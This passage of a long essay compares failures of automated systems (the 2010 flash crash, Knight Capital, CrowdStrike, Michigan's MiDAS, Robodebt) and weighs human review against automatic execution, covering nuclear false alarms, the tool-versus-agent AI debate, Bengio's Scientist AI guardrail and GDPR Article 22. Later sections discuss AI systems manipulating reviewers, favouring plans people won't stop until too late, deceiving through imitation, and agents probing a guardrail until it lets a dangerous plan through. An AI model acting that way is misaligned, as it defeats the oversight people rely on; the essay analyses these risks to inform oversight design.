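Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the 2010 crash and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). According to the official summary, which MarketWatch reprinted in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the market was already falling because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the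 S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.

The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the whole sale this time.

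A rule based on volume makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which hold contracts only briefly. They soon began selling the contracts to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Like the supermarket's milk orders, the program was responding partly to activity it had helped to create.

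At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not complete any trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). More buyers appeared, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising, which suggests that allowing time for buyers to appear mattered more than stopping this one seller.

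Other automatic pauses made things worse. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Many stopped at about the same time, and some then withdrew from the market, but the exchanges stayed open. For some shares, almost the only prices left were placeholders that firms had posted to meet their duty to quote a price, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they left the market with too few buyers. The five-second pause avoided this problem because it stopped trading for everyone at once.

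Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels, but let trades with smaller differences stand, even those that were 50% off.

The fund company's program had no check on price, and no rule paused trading in an individual share across all exchanges. Market-wide circuit breakers existed, but the fall did not trigger them. Within weeks, regulators responded with a trial scheme that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The scheme covered the companies in the S&P 500 from June 2010 and about a thousand large companies from September. Regulators also set clearer rules for cancelling trades.

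The fund company's program was only part of the cause. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", and pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the sale began. These conditions make it hard to know how the program would have performed on a calmer day. But markets have bad days fairly often, and a program authorized to sell $4.1 billion of contracts needs to work on those days too.

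### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Six months after the crash, the SEC adopted the market-access rule, which requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop its computers from sending erroneous orders or orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

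Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code called Power Peg, which divided a customer's order into smaller ones, sent them to the market, counted the shares traded, and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

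In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed the omission.

When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg received 212 customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

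Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. But the monitoring program did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its figures were delayed when trading was heavy.

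The technology staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff looked for the cause first. The company ultimately lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone understanding the cause. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so even a firm-wide limit of $200 million would have stopped the orders in about 80 seconds if Knight had connected it to the trading system.

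The market-access rule already called for a control like this. Knight's compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They hadn't considered what would happen if the system that sent orders to the market malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but did not look more widely for others. The chief executive still signed the annual certificate, attesting only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

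Knight later agreed to hire an independent consultant and, according to the SEC (2013), pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The case supports the Degree view's claim that well-known precautions can prevent this type of failure. It gives less support to the claim that firms will take those precautions, since Knight did not take them despite a legal duty, a recent warning and the risk to its own money.

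### CrowdStrike's update

In July 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's software runs in the most privileged part of Windows so that it can detect attacks early, but an error in it can therefore crash the whole machine. The company regularly sent out small files that described new methods of attack, and the software used them automatically. Customers could delay new versions of the software itself, but not these files.

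The file CrowdStrike sent on 19 July contained rules that used 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's later analysis found that an automatic checker had approved the file because the checker also assumed there would be 21 items. Earlier tests missed the fault because they accepted any value for the last item, so the software never had to read it. The checker and the file thus shared an error, and using one model to check a similar one has the same weakness.

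CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

The missing check was a staged release, in which a company sends an update to a few machines and waits before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed and the company could have stopped there. It has since introduced staged releases for these files, more tests, and more control for customers. Delay is risky in security work because attackers can use a new method while customers wait for protection. But a crash on this scale would be obvious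 within minutes, so the first stage could be short.

CrowdStrike also uses machine learning to recognise malicious programs. It played no part in this failure, which came from an ordinary programming error.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly, and the system's errors went on for 22 months. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and some of the cases dated back to 2007.

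The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are sets of if-then rules. A fully automatic case went through these steps:

1. MiDAS compared wages reported by employers with what the claimant had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online or 14 by post.
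3. If the claimant didn't reply, or chose certain answers, it recorded a finding of fraud. It did this even if the claimant denied giving false information intentionally.
4. It demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the sum overpaid, and gave the claimant 30 days to appeal.
5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, it arranged to take the money from tax refunds. The agency could then take the rest from wages.

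MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead the agency, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. It also sometimes created the discrepancy itself. According to another opinion in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over every week, including weeks in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing.

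One plaintiff had moved, and her questionnaire went to her old address. MiDAS issued the findings against her at night, completing the last steps within seconds. The agency charged her $9,355 for overpaid benefits and $22,702 in penalties, and took nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She said she had misreported her wages by mistake, although she later signed a court settlement that admitted fraud. Other claimants also learned of the findings against them only after the appeal deadline had passed, so the agency did not receive complaints that might have revealed the fault sooner.

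The state then began to check the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the automatic findings it had examined were wrong. The review had covered 22,427 cases out of about 53,600, according to the Associated Press (2017). A larger review, which the state described in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave a somewhat lower figure:

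| How the agency reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer started the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Nobody assigned cases to staff or to the computer at random, so this comparison does not establish that human involvement halves the error rate. The cases that reached an investigator may have included stronger evidence of fraud, in which case the agency would have reversed fewer of them even if the investigators had done nothing useful.

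Staff involvement could also mean very little. The court found that employees who decided cases used the same logic trees as MiDAS, and in some cases an employee opened the file but the computer made the finding. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), shows that employees missed the same error. In 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement, the agency had averaged the person's wages over a quarter. The procedure itself was wrong, so employees who followed it could make this error even if they were careful.

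A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. In other cases, the reviewers had new information. The reversal figures therefore measure how often the agency could not defend an accusation of fraud. They exclude the 4,955 cases already settled on appeal.

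The comparison is still useful as a warning. Even with an investigator involved, the agency reversed more than two findings in five. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised it to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review them, which would have been advisory use. But an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud. Reviewers would therefore have had good reasons to agree with the computer.

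The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified. After the reviews, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency blames computer errors for the wrongful accusations against about 40,000 people.

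Compensation took much longer and reached far fewer people. A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). In the separate federal case, an appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Justia summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

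### Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar averaging error over a year. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a yearly figure. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* describes how the Robodebt scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the scheme could automatically demand repayment.

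Suppose someone earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year is A$19,500 (13 × A$1,500). Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$750, so she appears to have earned A$750 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefits.

Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. The averaged figure makes it look as if she received A$300 too much each fortnight (half of 750 − 150). Over 13 fortnights, this comes to a debt of A$3,900, although she owes nothing. Averaging also makes her income look A$750 too low in each fortnight she worked, but that doesn't help her, because she wasn't receiving a benefit then.

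The method gives the right answer for someone whose earnings never change. But many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, according to an expert report to the Royal Commission into the scheme, summarised in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of ‘income averaging’ lacked basic common sense*. Students are particularly likely to have uneven earnings, because they may study for part of a tax year and work for the rest. The scheme therefore applied the method mostly to people for whom it was least accurate.

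The system did not check for evidence of what the person had earned in the fortnight in question, such as a payslip. The law required the government to use actual earnings, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Officials had used average earnings before, but relatively rarely and usually with the person's agreement, according to the Law Society Journal. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes for work done years earlier.

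Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, though Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Some recipients borrowed money or used their retirement savings to pay. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and the prime minister apologised.

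The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. It described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

The program correctly carried out a method that was wrong, so better software would not have fixed this. An employee who checked the arithmetic on each debt would have approved nearly all of them, but a lawyer who examined the method once, with the power to stop it, could have prevented hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts.

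### How the five compare

| Case | Speed | What the errors had in common | Time until the system stopped or paused | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 2010 | 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes | Many programs reacted to the same prices and volumes | 13 minutes | Prices soon recovered, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
| Knight Capital | Nearly 1,500 trades a second | The same old code on several servers | 45 minutes | Knight disposed of the shares at a large loss |
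| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | The same file | 78 minutes | Technicians could repair the machines, but slowly |
| MiDAS | About 60 automatic findings a day | The same rules | 22 months | The agency refunded money, often years later |
| Robodebt | About 330 notices a day | The same averaging method | More than four years | The government cancelled the debts, but could not undo the hardship |

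The benefit systems were by far the slowest and ran the longest. Under the damage formula, a slow system can do as much damage as a fast one if the delay is long enough. MiDAS produced about 60 automatic findings a day, counting only those in the final review. Six employees could have examined them all if each could properly examine ten cases a day.

Human review could therefore have worked in the benefit cases, as long as the reviewers could question the rules as well as apply them. The trading firms needed automatic limits, because most of the damage would have been done before a person understood the problem. CrowdStrike could have used either human review or automatic limits, since its staff could have watched the first machines to receive the file before sending it to the others.

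Speed only partly explains the difference in delay. Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop. CrowdStrike's customers noticed immediately because their computers stopped working. In Michigan and Australia, each error brought money to the government or promised to, and the cost fell on people who had little power and often did not understand what had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the market punishes careless use of AI fits the first two cases much better than it fits a government department collecting debts.

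People found it easier to reverse the computers' actions than their consequences. An exchange can cancel a trade within hours because it has a record of both sides. A government can cancel a debt just as easily, but by then the person may have sold a car to pay it or gone bankrupt. Anyone designing a reversible system therefore has to think about how quickly people will act on its outputs.

None of these failures came close to a catastrophe in Chin's sense. The 2010 crash and the CrowdStrike update spread through systems that millions of people rely on, and both suggest that an ordinary error could do much more harm if it affected something more dangerous than shares or office computers. But in every case people could shut down or correct the software without it resisting.

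### Why five failures can't give a failure rate

These cases are well documented because they went wrong. Courts and regulators don't hold inquiries into systems that work, so anyone who looks only at inquiries will conclude that unreviewed execution leads to disaster. Five failures would be alarming if there were only 50 such systems, but if there were 50,000, that might be a better record than people would have managed. Nobody has a reliable count of these systems.

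Knight's system for sending orders usually handled at least 1% of all trading in American shares, and the SEC had no reason to write about the days when it worked correctly. The five-second trading pause in 2010 also took effect without human review. If a person had needed to approve it, the price would probably have fallen much further before trading stopped.

The selection of cases can hide failures as well as successes. Michigan examined its old findings only after claimants, lawyers and a member of Congress had objected. The small losses that Carlini worries about might never attract that much attention, and the systems that caused them would then be counted as successes.

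## Whether advice is safer than automatic execution

Michigan's benefits agency could have let its computer recommend fraud findings and left the decisions to examiners. The argument for such an arrangement is short. A wrong output does harm only when someone or something acts on it, so a person who sees it first and can reject it has a chance to prevent the harm. How good that chance is depends on four conditions:

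- The reviewer has enough time to consider the output.
- She knows enough about the subject to judge it.
- She has some evidence that did not come from the machine.
- Nobody will overrule or punish her for refusing.

A reviewer who lacks one of these can still sign the form, but her signature may prevent very little. Michigan's examiners would have had limited power to refuse, because they would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer's result.

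### Fast machines and slow people

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He thought people could probably understand anything a machine did eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished. Understanding may then come too late to prevent harm, as when a driver knows why the car hit a wall but reacted too slowly to stop it.

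Wiener also pointed out that an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. If a bottle factory's program is set to maximize output, the owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He has plenty of time to intervene but doesn't know that he needs to, much like the officials in charge of a benefit system whose victims don't complain.

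When Wiener wrote, checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the games' scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

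Wiener's worry resembles what people now fear when they argue that AI risk differs in kind, although he put much of the blame on humans. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Requiring a person to approve each action would address part of his worry, since the machine would have to wait, but it would not help a person who needed years to understand what she was approving.

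### Three false nuclear alarms

Nuclear early-warning systems provide the strongest examples in favour of human review. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, computers gave false warnings of attack, and officers disbelieved them.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet strike. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

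On 3 June 1980, American command posts again received warnings of incoming missiles. The number of missiles kept changing and differed between posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers again found that the sensors had detected nothing. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

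On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

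In all three cases, the officers had evidence that the warning computers lacked. The American officers could ask the sensor stations directly, and Petrov could compare the report with what he knew about nuclear strategy. This evidence was valuable because it wasn't affected by the fault that caused the false alarm. Ground radar can fail too, but not because of the sunlight on clouds that can make a satellite report a false launch.

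There was also a statistical reason to doubt automatic launch. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. About 1,000 of every 1,001 warnings will then be false. A machine that launched missiles in response to every warning would start a war after about a year, even with a nearly perfect sensor.

These cases don't show how often human review works, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and the leaders had acted on it, there might be nobody left to study the failure. Petrov thought luck had played a part, since he had a civilian education and his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey. None of these systems could launch anything by itself, so an officer who believed a false alarm would still have had to convince others.

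In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A defence law signed the next month made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements deal with the power to refuse, but neither guarantees the other three conditions. Under either one, a president with six minutes to decide and no evidence except an AI system's summary would still count as being in control.

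### Tools and agents

The modern debate about advice began with a distinction between tools and agents. Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, drew it in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He criticised the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that very capable AI would have to be an agent.

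In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to say that such a program wants anything, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. It could still make ordinary errors, such as misunderstanding a question and ranking the wrong answer first.

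Most software keeps the calculation separate from the action, so Karnofsky argued that programmers could leave out the instruction to act. A tool that needed more data could recommend an experiment and explain why. He also suggested that people could gradually stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once these had proved reliable. That is sensible for Google Maps, but it can also turn an advisory system into an automatic one, and a good record on easy cases may be weak evidence of how the system will handle harder ones.

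Pat Hayes, an AI researcher who answered Alexander Kruel's questions, went further and saw no inherent danger in a superintelligent question-answering system. He compared it to an unworldly boffin who thinks about whatever people ask and has no wish to change the world. Some readers objected that a system that only wants to think would still have a use for more computers. Hayes could reply that his system doesn't even want to think. But considering only inherent danger leaves out a lot, because a system with no desires could still explain how to make a nerve agent to someone who wanted to use one.

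Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology, puts the danger at the point where computers stop being "our aids" and become "our replacements". In an essay for Edge, he uses Knight Capital to show what can happen when software that can't question its own actions is free to act. He sees a similar crisis in the nineteenth century, when factories and railways outgrew people's ability to keep track of them. This led to train crashes and shortages until punch-card machines and other data-processing systems caught up. If the comparison is right, it suggests that machines may end up doing much of the monitoring this time too.

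### Advice that nobody can check

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky accepted that tool AI might be the best approach but denied that it would be easy to make safe. He focused on the step where the tool explains its answer. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move to avoid losing the game, the full explanation is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. And if a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the right shape.

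People can sometimes check by experiment what they can't check by reasoning. For example, researchers could test the protein on cells and animals before giving it to a patient. Testing works well for medicines and software but badly for a plan to win a war or reorganise a country's economy, because nobody can be confident that the full plan will work the same way as a small trial.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that a superintelligent system asked to reduce suffering would probably recommend funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and running a certain piece of code, rather than present a choice between curing everyone and killing everyone. The reviewer couldn't tell where these steps led and would have to rely on the system's summary. Asking people to pick the best of several summaries wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know what the summaries left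 out. Armstrong therefore thinks that building a tool that summarises honestly involves most of the difficulty of building a safe agent.

He adds that people would abandon an openly murderous plan after the first few deaths, so the plan would fail and the system would give it a low score. The highest scores would go to plans that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late, so the system would favour seductive plans without intending to seduce anyone.

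Some of Armstrong's readers objected that Karnofsky meant a different kind of program, one whose reasoning people could inspect. They argued that a program that scores plans and then reports the scores has no incentive to make a plan attractive. Whether this objection holds depends on what the program scores. Suppose a program recommends diets. If it scores each diet by how much weight people would lose by following it exactly, the diet's appeal doesn't affect the score. If it scores each diet by how much weight people lose after receiving the recommendation, a tempting description raises the score. The second program is more useful, because a diet only works if people follow it, but it is also the one Armstrong's argument applies to.

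A system that can only give advice could also influence people directly. Bengio argues that AI could be catastrophically dangerous even if it had to act through people, as long as it could manipulate or pay them. There is now some evidence about manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

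This result weakens the idea that a person's consent is a reliable barrier. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, since they give little weight to appeals for charity. A trained reviewer with her own evidence should also be harder to persuade than a member of the public asked to donate. But a reviewer who has only the system's explanation is in much the same position as the donor.

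### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen thinks people will give up advisory systems even if those systems are safer. Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one.

Firms have an economic reason to skip human review, because the slowest step limits how fast they can decide. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another ten to check it. If a new program does its part in six seconds, the whole process still takes just over ten minutes, about half as long as before. A competitor that uses the same program and skips the check can decide about a hundred times as quickly. Hiring more reviewers would let the first firm make more decisions, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for each one. That wait would be ruinous in high-frequency trading but hardly matters when approving benefit claims.

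The reviewer can also make the results worse. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

A made-up example shows why this happens. Suppose a program gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors but also rejects 2% of the correct decisions. The second row shows what happens when the program improves and the reviewer does not.

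| Program's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct decisions she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | about 200 |

In the first case, the reviewer wrongly rejects about three correct decisions for every error she catches, and in the second about 33. If all mistakes did the same harm, the firm would be better off without her in both cases. If a wrong action does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong refusal, she is worth having in both. For a nuclear launch, the ratio is far higher. For an emergency brake, it may be reversed, because failing to brake for a child in the road is much worse than braking for a shadow. So advice is safer than execution where refusing or delaying does little harm and acting wrongly does a lot, but not in every case.

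Gwern's technical reason is that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking. A diagnostic program that can order a blood test will often do better than one limited to the patient's existing file. AI systems can also choose which data to learn from, or how long to spend on a hard question. Since an agent can always choose to only answer, Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

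That argument assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has learned when doing nothing is best. It is also an argument about performance, and a hospital might reasonably accept slightly worse diagnoses in return for a doctor's approval of anything invasive, because a program that can order tests could order the wrong one. Choosing which part of a scan to examine more closely carries no comparable danger, although Gwern counts that as an action too.

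Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools, because nearly all software could already work that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, for example, and people tend to notice only the programs they interact with. The leading AI companies now put much of their effort into agents, which supports Yudkowsky and Gwern on this point.

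Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that competition will make organisations abandon human review altogether. He says the legal profession learned to check AI-written briefs after some lawyers filed them unchecked and got into serious trouble. He expects similar trial and error elsewhere, with people delegating decisions that are unimportant or that AI makes reliably, and pulling back where trusting it has gone badly.

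One reader replied that people defer to experts all the time and will defer to a "superhuman" AI even more readily. The reader later pointed out that law has institutions that check careless use. A judge or an opposing lawyer has good reason to look up an invented case, and the lawyer who cited it is penalized for the mistake. The people billed under Robodebt had no such protection, and the scheme ran for more than four years. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors, so Lee's argument is more convincing for legal briefs than for the worst military uses.

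Lee accepts that combat is one of the harder cases. He can imagine an army letting a drone decide when to fire at an assigned target, but he expects generals to keep deciding how many drones to send and what they should attack. People might plausibly stay in charge this way, but they would be approving instructions, and most individual actions would take effect without review. If a drone mistook a civilian for a soldier, human control over strategy would not prevent the strike.

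### A predictor in place of the reviewer

If people are too slow to check an agent, another machine could check it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories to explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities.

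The AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would learn from people differently than today's chatbots do. A model that learns to imitate a used-car salesman will say that the car runs beautifully, while one that learns to explain him would estimate how well the car runs and how likely he is to praise it either way. Bengio and colleagues think imitation is one way current systems learn to deceive. Gwern has a related worry, that a pure predictor might contain something like an agent. He considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of one.

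A system that only makes predictions can still change what happens. If it announces that a candidate is certain to lose, her supporters may stay home. One proposal is to have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect the world, so that it would gain no accuracy by bringing about its own predictions. A second copy of the system could also block answers that would improperly influence an election.

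Researchers could use Scientist AI in their work, including work on building safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and software would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. This would remove the delay of waiting for a human, which Gwern worries about, and companies could keep their agents.

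Humans would not review each action under the guardrail, so safety would depend heavily on the risk limit. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and agents took ten million actions a day, it could let through nearly ten serious harms a day even if all its risk estimates were correct. Those estimates would also have to stay accurate when an agent searches for ways to reach its goal. An agent that tries thousands of plans until the guardrail accepts one is likely to find the plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

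Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training would have a single best solution and more computing would bring it closer to that solution. That would be an advantage over agents, which they say may become more deceptive with more training. But Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody has shown that a system this capable would stay free of goals. The plan includes several precautions against hidden goals, which suggests that its designers don't assume it will be free of them.

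### Where European law draws the line

Under European law, some rights depend on whether an automated system gives advice or executes decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of credit is a standard example.

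The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. This help comes after the decision, as does the British right to have someone review an automated benefit decision.

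The word "solely" seemed to exempt companies that only supplied information for someone else's decision. The German company SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sells them to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score, it gave her only a general explanation because it regarded the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

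The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was low. The judges also saw that, under a narrower reading, the lender could say that a person had made the decision, SCHUFA could say that it had made none, and the woman would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, the only company able to give one.

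The judgment applies a test based on how an output is used, which is better than relying on the software's label. SCHUFA's score was formally advice, but in practice an applicant with a low score was in nearly the same position as one whom a computer had rejected outright.

Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities apply the same idea to the reviewer, whose involvement doesn't count if it is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines therefore cover her power and knowledge, and at least part of her need for evidence beyond the score, but they set no minimum time for the review.

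It is still hard to tell when people rely too heavily on advice. Suppose a bank's loan officers follow a computer's recommendation in 98% of cases. They may be accepting whatever it recommends without checking, or they may be reading every file and finding that the recommendation is usually right. To find out, someone would have to give the officers some cases in which the recommendation was wrong and see how many they noticed.

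## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Psychologists and doctors have run many tests in which they deliberately give people some wrong advice and count how often they notice. In some tests people followed most of the wrong advice, while in others they were more likely to reject advice that was right. Much seems to depend on how hard it is to disagree with the machine and on whether its error is a false alarm or a missed problem.

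### Students and pilots

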